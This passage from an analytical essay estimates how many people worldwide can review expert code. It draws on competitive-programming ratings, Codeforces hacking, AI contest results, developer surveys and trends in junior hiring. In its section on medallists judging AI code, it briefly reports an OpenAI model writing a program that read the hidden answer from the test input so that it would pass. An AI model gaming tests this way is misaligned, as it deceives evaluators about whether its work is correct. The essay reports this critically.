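| Legendary grandmaster | 3000 | About 60 |

The six-contest rule exists because early ratings mean little. One newcomer's Codeforces rating rose from 363 after the first contest to 861 after the fourth, although this person had solved only two problems in total. The rating then barely changed over the next two contests.

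Jarekczek (2022), in *Users colors stats 2010-2021*, used a looser rule, counting anyone who had entered at least one rated contest in the previous six months. Zheng and colleagues put the active community at around 170,000, nearly twice 123gjweq2's figure, without saying how they defined "active".

A looser rule seems to add mostly weak or occasional contestants. Zheng and colleagues place a rating of 1992 in the top 2.3%, which would be about 3,900 of 170,000 people. That fits well with 123gjweq2's figure of 5,400 people rated 1900 or above, since 1900 is a lower threshold.

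A stricter rule, however, can exclude some of the best programmers. Four of the ten highest-rated users Codeforces listed in spring 2026, including the leader, are missing from oanor's *GET /v1/top*, a copy of the site's ranking that covers only active users. The other six have the same ratings in both lists. The four missing users can presumably still reason about algorithms.

The count also depends on whether it uses current or peak ratings. The eight highest-rated people on the active list were all between 129 and 581 points below their personal bests. This is normal because a personal best partly reflects a lucky run, but it means that many more people have reached 2400 than hold that rating today. Some people also have more than one account, and some excellent contestants compete only on other sites.

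The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), in which university students compete in teams of three, provides a second measure. ICPC reports that 60,948 students from 3,148 institutions in 103 countries took part in its regional contests in the 2026 contest year. Up to 140 teams, or 420 people, qualify for the World Finals, about 0.7% of the students who entered.

That figure leaves out some very strong students, because each university can send only one team. Each person can compete in at most two World Finals, so new people keep reaching them. Ten years of finals with 140 three-person teams would have 4,200 places, filled by 2,100 to 4,200 different people. Most of them will have graduated, and many may no longer enter contests. A reasonable guess is that a few thousand people have been finalists or grandmasters and still work with software, though the two groups overlap and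 nobody has tracked what they do now.

### Hacks are a kind of code review

Finding a flaw in an algorithm takes much of the same reasoning as designing the algorithm. The reader has to work out what the program does with every possible input, including ones its author overlooked. Contestants practise this constantly on their own programs, because a single missed case can lose them all the points for a problem.

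Codeforces also lets contestants look for faults in other people's programs. In a standard round, contestants whose solution has passed the preliminary tests can lock it, which prevents further changes, and then read rivals' solutions to the same problem. If they see a fault, they can submit an input that makes the program fail, which is called a hack. A successful hack earns 100 points, and a failed attempt loses 50.

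Suppose a problem asks for the total of up to 200,000 prices, each as high as a billion. One contestant stores the total in a variable that can't hold more than about 2.1 billion. The preliminary tests use small prices, so the program passes. A rival notices the limit and submits three prices of a billion each, and the program prints the wrong total.

Hacking is close to what a qualified reviewer does, since the program looks right and has already passed some tests. It also leaves better evidence than a Reviewed-by tag, because a successful hack proves that the program was wrong. Codeforces adds the input from each successful hack to the problem's final tests.

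There seem to be no published figures on whether higher-rated contestants are better at hacking. The share of attempts that succeed would be a poor measure of reviewing skill anyway. A successful hack gains 100 points and a failed one loses 50, so an attempt is worth making whenever its chance of success is above one in three. A contestant who follows this rule will fail often, while one who hacks only when certain will almost never fail. Attempts also don't show how many faulty programs a contestant read and mistook for correct ones. The strongest contestants may rarely hack if they can earn more points by solving another problem.

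A better test would give everyone the same programs, some of them faulty, and rate reviewers the way Codeforces rates contestants. Each fault would have a difficulty, and a reviewer would have a 50% chance of finding a fault whose difficulty equalled their rating. In the 2021 review experiment, the detection rate was 65% for the SQL injection and 21% for the unchecked quantity, which would make the unchecked quantity about 335 points harder to find on the Codeforces scale.

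A scale of this kind would allow fair comparisons between people who had reviewed different code. Raw percentages mislead when some problems are harder than others. Zheng and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini-high model solved 75% of the problems that used one common technique and 37% of those that used another. But its estimated rating was 1923 on the first set and 2495 on the second, because the second set was much harder.

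Contest organisers already treat a high rating as a sign of reviewing skill. According to Zheng and colleagues, the volunteers who check new Codeforces problems typically come from the top 1% of the community, and the coordinators who oversee them from the top 0.1%. The volunteers try to anticipate every wrong or slow solution that might pass, and write inputs to catch it. Relying on highly rated people may well be a good choice, but contestants still find successful hacks afterwards, so even these checkers miss some faults.

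### What contests leave out

Contest programs differ from expert code most clearly in length. Zheng and colleagues describe one difficult problem whose solution fits in twenty lines once the contestant spots the key idea. A contest program also contains no older code by other people, and nobody has to maintain it later. A reader needs only the program and the problem statement.

The faulty change to the sensor driver is the opposite case, because the rule it breaks is in another file. A legendary grandmaster who didn't know the rule could miss the fault, while an average programmer who had once broken it by mistake would object immediately.

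Some contest habits may be harmful in real software. Contest problems come with stated limits on every input, so contestants learn not to check them, but an attacker can send real software any input. The unchecked quantity in the 2021 experiment was this kind of fault. Nobody has shown that contestants are worse at finding such faults, and many surely learn to check inputs at work, but their rating is not evidence that they do.

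There is little evidence about how contestants perform at work. Peter Norvig, a former director of research at Google, said that winning programming contests correlated with worse job performance among the people Google hired. He later said that the correlation disappeared with more data.

Even if that correlation had lasted, it would have been hard to interpret. If a company hires some people for their contest results and others for their experience, its contest winners will tend to have less experience than their colleagues. They could then do slightly worse on average even if contest skill helped everyone who had it. Job performance also covers far more than code review, so a useful study would need to measure the faults people find in code.

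### Medallists as judges of AI code

AI researchers have used top contestants to judge programs that models write. For LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of contest problems for testing AI models, Zheng and colleagues recruited medallists from international contests. The medallists labelled each problem by the techniques it requires, and a second expert checked each label. The researchers didn't want to rely on Codeforces' labels, because anyone who has submitted a correct solution, even a copied one, can edit them.

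The medallists also reviewed, line by line, 125 failed programs by OpenAI's o3-mini and 125 by human contestants with similar ratings. They found 34 more mistakes in the logic of the algorithm in the model's programs than in the human ones, but 25 fewer in turning an algorithm into code. A list of passes and failures would not have shown this difference, and finding it requires someone who understands the problem.

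But the medallists had an easier task than a code reviewer. All 250 programs had already failed the hidden tests, so the medallists only had to explain why. A reviewer usually doesn't know whether the code has a fault. The study therefore doesn't measure how many of the faulty programs the medallists would have approved if nobody had run the tests.

Reading the code did uncover something that tests could have missed. In one problem, a program had to work out a hidden formula by sending queries to the contest's computer. When people test such programs for hacks, the input includes the formula. The related model o3-mini-high wrote a program that looked for the formula in the input and printed it if it was there. Otherwise, the program printed a fixed guess. It would have failed in the real contest, but a carelessly built test set-up could have accepted it.

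The medallists were also far better than the models they judged. In 2025, the best model in the study had a rating of 2116, and no model solved a problem rated above 3000. Those scores are now out of date. Researchers still use the problems, but often without human judges. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), for example, scored a model on the easy and medium problems with automatic tests.

### AI has overtaken the best contestants

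AI systems now beat the best people at these contests. In July 2026 an OpenAI system played an exhibition match against the finalists of the AtCoder World Tour Finals. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points. The best human scored 4,300, and two of the problems were not solved by any human.

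A month later, a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models attempted the problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the main programming contest for school pupils. It scored 535.4 out of 600 under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions, according to *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026). A gold medal required 361.12. The winner among nearly 400 contestants, Xu Qiwen, scored 498.27, according to *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (People's Daily Online, 2026).

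| Contest | Best AI result | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|
| IOI 2024 | 49th percentile | Just missed a bronze medal |
| IOI 2025 | 98th percentile | Behind five of 330 contestants |
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | 12 of 12 problems | No team solved all 12 |
| AtCoder finals 2026 | 8,300 points | Best human 4,300 |
| IOI 2026 | 535.4 points | Best human 498.27 |

The AI systems in the first four rows are OpenAI's. At the 2025 ICPC finals, GPT-5 solved 11 problems and an experimental model solved the last one, according to Willison (2025). Google's Gemini solved 10, including one that no university team solved, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

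Part of this success comes from checking. On the 2025 IOI problems, the smaller of Ginsburg's two models scored 130 points before its special training and 291 after it. When the researchers also had it write many solutions, evaluate them and use the feedback to improve them, it reached 468, so checking and revising added slightly more points than the training did. The method suits contests because they give clear feedback on whether a solution works, which a kernel developer often doesn't get until something breaks.

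These results also make online ratings less useful as evidence about people. A contestant who secretly uses a strong model can now outscore every honest one, so a high rating from 2026 is less trustworthy than one from a few years ago. Zheng and colleagues found that the ratings of three models fell sharply in 2025 contests. They suggested that problem setters might have chosen problems that models do badly on, partly to limit cheating. Results from supervised contests such as the IOI and the ICPC finals are now better evidence of what a person can do alone.

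### Judging a solution you couldn't have written

If AI systems write better contest programs than any human, people who judge their work will often face solutions they couldn't have written themselves. Someone who can't solve a problem may still find an input that makes a wrong solution fail, as a hacker does, and one such input is enough to prove the solution wrong.

The contest results also make the AI's lead look larger than it is, because contestants have only a few hours. The judges solve every problem before each ICPC World Finals, so people had already solved the one that no university team solved in 2025. A person with a week and a good explanation can understand many solutions that they would never have found in an afternoon.

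Accepting a solution is harder than rejecting one, because the judge has to be confident about every input. A common method is to write a second program that is too slow for the contest but so simple that it is almost certainly right, and to compare the two programs' outputs on many small inputs. This method takes far less skill than finding the fast solution.

Sometimes the slow program can check everything. The twenty-line solution mentioned above is for a game played on a row of up to 500,000 coloured cells, and it needs a certain value for every length of row. Calculating them all directly would take longer than the one second the contest allows, but from a length of 100 onwards the values repeat every 34 lengths. A judge who doesn't know why they repeat can still calculate every value the slow way, in about 125 billion simple steps, which takes a modern computer minutes. If the pattern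 holds at every length up to 500,000, that part of the solution is right.

The check works because the problem statement limits the size of the row and defines the correct answer. Without that limit and definition, the judge has to follow the argument for why the program works, and a model's explanation may not help. Zheng and colleagues found that models often gave confident but incorrect justifications for their solutions. In Kaufman's experiment, explanations didn't help the programmers overall.

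A contest rating measures only a person's chance of solving a problem, so an AI company can't use it to predict how reliably that person will judge solutions to problems they probably couldn't solve. By the rating formula, a grandmaster rated 2400 would solve a 3000-rated problem about 3% of the time. The same person might correctly judge a solution to it 60% or 95% of the time, depending on whether they can write a slow but correct program to compare it with, how long they have, and how subtle the bug is.

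Top contestants are therefore likely to be most useful for reviewing expert code that contains a hard algorithm with a clearly defined right answer, such as the part of a compiler that decides which values to keep in the processor's fastest memory. A grandmaster could check that algorithm while a maintainer checks how it fits into the rest of the compiler. The maintainer's knowledge matters much more for a change like the one to the sensor driver.

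## How many people could review expert code worldwide?

Perhaps 60,000 people could review at least one kind of expert code, though the number could plausibly be anywhere from about 10,000 to 300,000. This includes people who have the skill but not the time, such as an engineer who could review a compiler but spends every day in meetings. Far fewer people could review any particular code base today.

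### From all developers to qualified reviewers

One way to estimate the number is to start with all professional developers and multiply by a series of shares:

N = P × s × d × r

- P is the number of professional developers.
- s is the share of them with long experience, taken here as 11 years or more.
- d is the share of those experienced developers who work on expert code.
- r is the share of that last group who can find most of the serious faults in such code.

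JetBrains uses the same kind of multiplication to estimate, for example, how many developers in the United States use Python. Its figure of 20.8 million professional developers can serve as P. With first guesses of 30% for s, 5% for d and 20% for r, the result is about 62,000 people.

Only P has a source so far. The true number is about 7,800 if all three guesses are twice the correct values, and about 500,000 if they are all half.

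The number of developers who use the programming language Go is simpler to estimate, and the range is much narrower. *How Many Go Developers Are There?* (Cox, 2017) multiplies the number of developers by the share who use Go. Its latest version, from August 2021, gives an estimate of 1.6 to 2.5 million. Surveys routinely ask developers which languages they use, but a survey question can't establish who would catch a use-after-free bug.

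### How many developers have long experience?

According to JetBrains, 8.4 million of the world's 20.8 million developers, or about 40%, were 35 or older in 2025. Its figures for India also include years of professional experience, which can be used to check whether age is a good guide to experience. There, 587,000 developers were 35 or older and 703,000 had at least 11 years' experience. These numbers are close enough to suggest that s could be as high as 40% worldwide.

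Other figures suggest a lower estimate. The 703,000 experienced developers in India are 25% of the country's total. JetBrains' *The State of Java 2025* (2025) reports that nearly half of Java developers have at least six years' professional experience. In India, about half of the developers with at least six years' experience have at least 11. If the same is true of Java developers, about a quarter of them have at least 11 years' experience.

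The Indian figures also show how unreliable such breakdowns are. In 2024, JetBrains estimated that India had 407,000 developers with at least 11 years' experience, so the group grew by 296,000 in a year. Only 559,000 developers had six to ten years' experience in 2024. If they were spread evenly across those five years, about 112,000 of them would have moved into the more experienced group. Most of the growth must have another cause, probably a different mix of respondents.

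JetBrains' *Developer Ecosystem Survey 2025* (2025) had 24,534 respondents, and JetBrains weighted their answers by country, employment, programming language and other factors. But the company required only 300 responses per region from outside its own channels, and it warns that the results may still fluctuate unexpectedly.

Surveys that rely on keen volunteers produce higher shares of experienced developers. About 53% of respondents to Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey* (2025) had been coding for 11 years or more, including unpaid years. Stack Overflow (2025) recruited them mainly through its own website, emails and social media, which are likely to reach its most active users. The survey by State of CSS (2026) was aimed at people who design web pages. About 1,100 of its roughly 3,500 respondents had less than ten years' experience, so about two-thirds had ten or more.

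SlashData's *The Pulse Report* (2025), which includes students and hobbyists, found that 45% of developers had more than six years' experience, so the share with 11 or more years must be lower. Together, the surveys make 25% to 40% a reasonable range for s, and the first guess of 30% is still reasonable.

The formula filters by long experience, which is convenient but isn't a good test of ability. It misses anyone who became a good reviewer in five years, and in the 2021 review experiment, years of experience didn't predict who found the vulnerability. In some specialities, the filter would exclude most of the experts. For example, *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) reports that most vulnerability researchers, who look for flaws that attackers could use, leave the profession within a decade.

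### How many work on expert code?

The surveys don't have a category for expert code. The closest is JetBrains' "system software", which 501,000 developers in India work on, or 18% of developers there. Nine percent write software for small computers built into other devices, and many of them probably also work on system software.

The 18% is probably too high for d. Developers could choose more than one kind of software, and the seven most common kinds add up to 191%, so many people who chose system software must also work on something else. The category is also broad enough to include a lot of code that any competent colleague could review. But it may leave out difficult code in databases and trading systems, and India's mix of work may not be typical. A range of 2% to 18% for d seems reasonable, but only the 18% has a source.

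Multiplying separate survey shares can also give the wrong estimate when experience and field of work are related. Suppose 5% of all developers work on expert code, and half of those have long experience, compared with 30% of developers in general. Then 2.5% of all developers have long experience and work on expert code, but multiplying 30% by 5% gives only 1.5%. Correcting this error alone would raise the estimate from 62,000 to 104,000.

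### How many would find most of the serious faults?

No survey measures r, and the experiments described earlier tested mostly ordinary developers on short programs. Experienced kernel developers might do much better on kernel code, or worse if the faults there are much harder to find. The 20% used here is a guess, and anything from 5% to 50% is hard to rule out.

The answer also depends heavily on what counts as "most". Suppose 312,000 people have long experience and work on expert code (20.8 million × 30% × 5%), and their detection rates follow a bell curve with an average of 35% and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The table shows how many of them would pass a test at three thresholds.

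| Faults a reviewer must find | Share who pass (r) | People |
|---|---|---|
| At least 40% | 37% | About 115,000 |
| At least 50% | 16% | About 50,000 |
| At least 60% | 5% | About 15,000 |

Nobody's ability differs between the rows, yet the first total is almost eight times the last.

The Linux kernel provides a rough check on an estimate of 62,000 qualified reviewers. If 5% of professional developers work on expert code, there are about a million of them, and 62,000 is 6% of that group. The kernel has an estimated 400 to 800 regular reviewers, or 17% to 34% of the 2,362 people who wrote changes for version 7.0. The same shares of about a million developers would be roughly 180,000 to 350,000 reviewers.

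That figure is probably too high, because reviewing every week doesn't prove that someone finds most of the serious faults, and the kernel may attract unusually capable developers. But about a fifth of the authors were first-time contributors, which makes the share of reviewers smaller than it would be in an established team. The comparison is a reason to take the upper half of the range seriously.

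### Which guess matters most?

The next table changes one share at a time and keeps the others at their first values.

| Share | Range | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Long experience (s) | 25% to 40% | 52,000 to 83,000 |
| Works on expert code (d) | 2% to 18% | 25,000 to 225,000 |
| Finds most serious faults (r) | 5% to 50% | 16,000 to 156,000 |

The estimate is about 5,000 if all three shares are at their lowest and about 750,000 if all are at their highest. But if the errors in the shares are independent, they are unlikely to all be extreme in the same direction. Treating each range as a typical error and combining them on a logarithmic scale, using the standard rule for independent errors, gives about 12,000 to 310,000, which is rounded here to 10,000 to 300,000.

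The number of professional developers affects the estimate much less. JetBrains' average error of 14% would change the estimate only to between about 54,000 and 71,000. Using SlashData's count of 36.5 million professionals would raise it to about 110,000, but many of the extra people have another main job, so a smaller share of them probably work on expert code.

The biggest obstacle to a better estimate is r, which has a slightly wider range than d and is harder to narrow. A survey could narrow d by asking developers whether they mainly work on kernels, compilers, cryptography or similar code. Narrowing r would require having a representative group of those developers review realistic changes with known faults.

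### Why languages and job titles mislead

The number of people who use a programming language is not enough to estimate how many could review expert code written in it. Several important compilers are written in C++, for example, and SlashData counted 16.3 million people who used the language in 2025. If 1% of them could review such a compiler, there would be 163,000 potential reviewers, but there would be only 163 if one in 100,000 could. The survey provides no basis for choosing between these figures, because someone can write C++ for decades without learning how a compiler turns it into machine instructions.

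People who say they use a language may also use it only occasionally. In SlashData's survey, the shares of developers who use each of the five most popular languages add up to more than 220%, so many people must use three or more. About 35% use C++, but only 12% of the professional developers JetBrains surveyed in India in 2024 chose it as one of up to three primary languages. The two surveys cover different people, but some of the gap probably arises because SlashData's figure includes occasional users.

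SlashData's count of C++ users also grew by 73% in three years. People who took up C++ during that time had at most three years' practice, so growth in users is a poor measure of growth in the number of people who can review compiler code.

Job titles are no better a guide to who can review expert code. A start-up might call someone a senior developer after three years, while a large company might expect ten. JetBrains' figures for India include 488,000 software architects, who design the overall structure of programs, up 40% in a year. They are 17% of developers there, but only 6% of Stack Overflow's respondents gave architect as their role. The questions differ, since JetBrains seems to let people choose several titles. Promotion can also take people away from code. In SlashData's survey, 12% of developers were IT managers or heads of technology.

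### Adding up the people who can be counted

A second approach is to add up groups of likely reviewers whose members leave public records.

| Group | People |
|---|---|
| Regular reviewers of the Linux kernel | 400 to 800 (estimate) |
| Active grandmasters on Codeforces | About 700 |
| People who can add changes to PostgreSQL | About 30 |
| curl's security team | 6 |
| Total | About 1,100 to 1,500 |

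The total counts people twice if they belong to two groups. It also includes grandmasters and kernel reviewers who may not be qualified. Without the grandmasters, the total is about 400 to 800.

Security auditors are missing from the table because nobody has counted them. An estimated 210,000 to 440,000 people regularly read source code for security. If 20% of them are qualified reviewers, that is 42,000 to 88,000 people. This range includes the top-down estimate, but both calculations use the same guess for r, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

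The total of very roughly a thousand is best read as a minimum, because the people missing from public records almost certainly far outnumber any counted wrongly. Engineers who review the code of Windows, Apple's systems, commercial databases and computer chips work inside companies that don't publish their review records. Other specialists avoid attention. DeSombre Bernsen describes an international industry of private firms that find flaws and sell governments ways to exploit them, and many of these firms don't advertise openly.

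This hidden industry may not be large, but it is productive. DeSombre Bernsen reports that about half of the previously unknown flaws that Google found attackers using in 2023 and 2024 came from commercial vendors that sell to governments. An article in War on the Rocks, a website about defence, describes China as relying on a relatively small pool of elite civilian hackers to find weaknesses in American systems. Some of these hackers are well known from competitions and bug bounties, but others may never appear in public.

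The top-down estimate is about 50 times the number of people in the table. It implies that the world has about 80 to 160 times as many qualified reviewers as the Linux kernel has regular ones. That is plausible given how many other operating systems, compilers, browsers, databases and devices there are, but far from proven. A world total of 2,000 would mean that the kernel alone had between a fifth and two-fifths of all qualified reviewers. The public records therefore make very low totals hard to believe, but they set no upper limit.

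### What other people have guessed

Published estimates cover only particular specialities. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) estimated that "maybe a few hundred" people can write proofs like those for seL4, but called this a wild guess. seL4 is a small operating system kernel that researchers have mathematically proved to meet its specification. Its 8,700 lines of code required 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years of work. This suggests the work is hard, but doesn't tell us how many people can do it.

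*The expert survey on formal methods* (Garavel, 2020) gives a loose comparison. Its organisers chose experts to question about formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software. They started with 94 names and reached 230 after consulting colleagues and a 92-page bibliography, then cut the list to 170 because space to print the answers was limited.

The final search more than doubled the list, so the list may well have missed many more experts. It also covered leading figures from the whole field, some of whom may never have worked on a proof like seL4's. The list fits Kleppmann's guess but doesn't confirm it. Writing a proof is also a different skill from finding faults by reading code, so neither number can replace N.

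The estimate for cryptography is higher. Virus Bulletin's *Backdoored standards show we desperately need more cryptographers* (2013) guessed that there were "a few thousand, perhaps even fewer" real experts in elliptic-curve cryptography, a widely used way to protect data. The article argued that most mathematics students never study the underlying theory, and that many mathematicians who know it don't understand computers well enough to turn it into safe code.

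The formula can test whether a few thousand is plausible. If there were 3,000 such experts and r were 20%, about 15,000 experienced developers, or one in 400 worldwide, would have to work on elliptic-curve code. That seems like a lot for such a narrow subject, so "perhaps even fewer" may be closer to the truth. But the guess is 13 years old, r could be much higher among people who choose this work, and some of the experts are academics, whom JetBrains doesn't count.

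### Why a single code base has so few

Having many capable reviewers worldwide doesn't guarantee that one of them will look at a particular change. Schneier's *The Human Side of Heartbleed* describes a serious flaw in OpenSSL, an encryption library that thousands of large companies used for free. A volunteer introduced the mistake in 2011, and one other person approved it. None of the companies reviewed the code afterwards, and the flaw eventually affected half a million websites. Schneier thought the mistake should have been obvious in retrospect, so many people could probably have found it if they had looked.

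Other faults depend on knowledge that very few people have, such as the registry's rule in the sensor driver example. At least 50 people each review about one set of changes a week to the kernel's networking code. If all of them are qualified, they are about one in 1,200 of the estimated 62,000 reviewers worldwide. Even the 564 people who replied on the networking list and have at least ten years' experience in the kernel would be fewer than one in 100. For a smaller part of the code, such as network encryption, there may be close to one person who could take over at short notice.

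The top-down estimate leaves out the 95% of experienced developers who don't work on expert code, almost six million people, though some of them could learn to review it. If 1% became qualified to review some expert code within a year, that would add about 59,000 people and nearly double the total. Nobody has measured whether 1% is realistic, and none of these people could help a project that has to decide on a change this week.

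## Is the supply of capable reviewers growing or shrinking?

The number of people who can review expert code is probably still growing, because the many developers who started before 2023 are gaining experience. It could start to shrink in the 2030s, because fewer young people in the United States are studying computing or getting their first programming job, and beginners who rely heavily on AI seem to learn less. Nobody has tracked the number of qualified reviewers over time, so these are inferences from figures about developers in general.

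### From first change to trusted reviewer

A future kernel reviewer usually starts by sending in small fixes, which experienced developers criticise. The newcomer then takes on harder changes, starts to comment on other people's changes, and eventually vouches for them. No one seems to have published a measurement of how many years this takes.

Five to ten years is a reasonable guess for how long it takes to learn to review expert code, but the careers of current reviewers give only hints. The usefulness of Microsoft reviewers' comments levelled off after about a year, while curl's security team and many of the kernel's networking reviewers have contributed for five years or more. Long careers don't show how long the learning took, because someone with 15 years' experience may have been a good reviewer after four.

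Most newcomers leave long before that. Corbet followed the 5,424 developers who first contributed to the Linux kernel between early 2019 and mid-2022. The groups in the table overlap.

| Newcomers who contributed to | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only one release | 1,943 | 36% |
| Exactly two releases | 883 | 16% |
| At least four releases | About 1,740 | 32% |
| At least one release in 2025 | 1,067 | 20% |

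Two of them contributed to every release from 5.0 to 6.19. Many of those who left may never have meant to stay. Some, for example, may only have needed to fix one bug for an employer.

Keeping a fifth of newcomers is probably enough to hold the number of kernel reviewers steady. The 1,067 who were still active arrived over about three and a half years, or roughly 300 a year. The kernel has an estimated 400 to 800 regular reviewers. If each of them reviews for 15 years, the project needs 27 to 53 new ones a year. Between one in 11 and one in six of the newcomers who stayed would have to become regular reviewers, which seems achievable if their employers give them the time.

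The kernel attracted a record 807 newcomers in version 7.3, up from an average of 271 per release in Corbet's study. If a fifth of them stay, that release will have added about 160 lasting contributors instead of 54. But AI has made it much easier to send in a first change, so a smaller share may stay, and nobody will know how many did before about 2029. If the share is below about 7%, version 7.3 will have added fewer lasting contributors than the average release in the study.

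### Fewer students, more developers

Enrolment in computer and information science at four-year US colleges was 12.4% lower in autumn 2026 than a year earlier, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). It fell by 12.3% at two-year colleges and by 10.4% among graduate students, while total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly. The final figures will come out in January.

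The number of students starting the subject may have fallen by much more than the total, because the total includes people who enrolled years ago. If a college had four year groups of equal size and nobody changed subject, a 12.4% fall in the total would mean that the new class was about half the size of the one that had just graduated. In reality, some existing students probably switched to other subjects.

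Even so, the number of future reviewers may not fall as sharply as enrolment. Students who chose computing mainly for the pay may be the first to go elsewhere, and they may have been the least likely to spend years learning a kernel. The enrolment figures also cover only the United States. JetBrains counts about as many professional developers in India as in the United States, and more in China.

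SlashData's worldwide survey shows a similar shift in age. The share of developers aged 18 to 24 fell from nearly a third in early 2022 to 23% in early 2025, while the share aged 35 to 44 rose from 22% to 26%. SlashData concluded that fewer young people were entering development and more experienced developers were staying.

But SlashData's estimate of all developers grew by half over those three years, so the number aged 18 to 24 rose even though their share fell. Multiplying the shares by the totals gives about 9.6 million in 2022 and 10.9 million in 2025. The number aged 35 to 44 rose much faster, from about 6.8 million to 12.3 million. Some of these older developers may have taken up software in mid-career, or may only use visual tools, so they may not all have long experience.

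SlashData's count of amateur developers fell by more than a million in the year to early 2025. This is a clearer warning, because hobbyists have traditionally been a source of new professionals.

### First jobs are harder to find

Payroll records show that young people's employment has fallen in the US occupations most exposed to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) updates their August 2025 study. It uses records from the payroll company ADP for firms that appeared in its data every month from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms employed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers. The researchers ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could take over and divided them into five groups.

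Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI. In the other three groups, it grew by about 10%. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89% of its starting level instead of 110%). The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than losing more of those they had.

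Software developers are in the most exposed group. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, updated monthly, shows a large fall in the number of developers aged 22 to 25, smaller falls in the next-youngest groups, and growth among older ones. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) put the fall among young developers at 20%. It also reported that US software job listings had risen by 15%, led by senior and AI-related roles.

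Job advertisements have shifted in the same direction. *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) examined nearly all online vacancies in the United States and found that those for junior developers fell by 14% to 15% relative to those for senior ones after ChatGPT's release. The drop was smaller in related technical occupations, and there was none in mechanical engineering. A relative fall can occur even if junior vacancies increase. For example, if senior vacancies grew by 20% and junior ones by 3%, the relative fall would be about 14%.

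### Is AI the cause?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. The most obvious alternative explanation is that companies hired too many developers during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose. The gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which counts against this. The gap is also concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks. Employment has been flat or rising in occupations where AI mainly helps people do the work themselves.

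The gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations, so a slump in software isn't the only cause. This result doesn't explain why software companies in particular hired fewer young people.

Other results weaken the case that AI is responsible. Some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for how much education each occupation requires, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), which summarizes the update, adds that estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to technical choices. With the fullest set of adjustments, the declines became statistically significant only in 2024, and the dashboard's notes attribute earlier declines mainly to causes other than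 AI.

Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, tested whether growth in programmer employment had slowed because programmers worked in industries that were doing badly. They calculated how many programmers the United States would have if programmers had remained a constant share of each industry's workforce. Programmer employment kept growing after ChatGPT's release, but even after adjusting for changes in industry size, it grew about 3% a year more slowly than before. Something therefore seems to have affected programmers in particular, though the timing alone doesn't show that it was AI.

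An October 2026 analysis by Yale's Budget Lab, however, found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*. The analysis covers the whole labour market, so a change affecting mainly young people in some occupations could be hard to see.

AI has probably contributed to the fall in junior hiring, especially since 2024, but nobody can say how much. The cause matters to the supply of reviewers mainly because it affects how long the fall will last. If interest rates caused it, the profession may lose only a few years' worth of beginners, but if companies are giving beginners' work to AI, hiring could fall further as the models improve.

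### Do people learn less when AI helps?

People who do get a job may also learn less from it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment, run through Anthropic, with 52 programmers, most of them freelance or professional developers. None had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it, and half of them could use an AI assistant that could write both programs in full. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on understanding the concepts, reading code that used the library, and finding errors in that code.

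The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic. The paper also reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

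The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on code reading. Both groups had read code during the tasks, but the people without AI had run into more errors and had to work out the causes themselves. The debugging gap is worrying for code review because a reviewer needs to recognise why code that looks reasonable will fail.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups:

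| How they used AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Relied on AI more and more | 4 | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix their errors | 4 | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three groups averaged about 69%, slightly above those who had no AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. But the groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so people who ask for explanations may simply be better at learning.

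The experiment took about an hour and the quiz came straight afterwards, so the results don't show what happens over years of work. The experiment also used GPT-4o, an old chatbot that answered questions. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from agents, which require less thought from the user.

In an early trial, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. About a quarter still did in the next trial, even after the researchers warned them not to.

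### Experts and beginners

Participants at the Computing Research Association's workshop thought that AI widens the gap between developers. Burns and colleagues report that AI makes highly skilled engineers much more productive, while less capable ones don't fully understand the generated code, come to depend on it, and eventually lose skills. They expect a similar split between stronger and weaker students. These views are based on experienced people's judgement rather than an experiment.

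In Shen and Tamkin's study, participants without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. More than half of all participants had been coding for at least seven years, but they were new to Trio. An expert reviewer who moves to an unfamiliar part of the kernel is in a similar position, so AI could slow experts' learning too, at least when they let it do the work.

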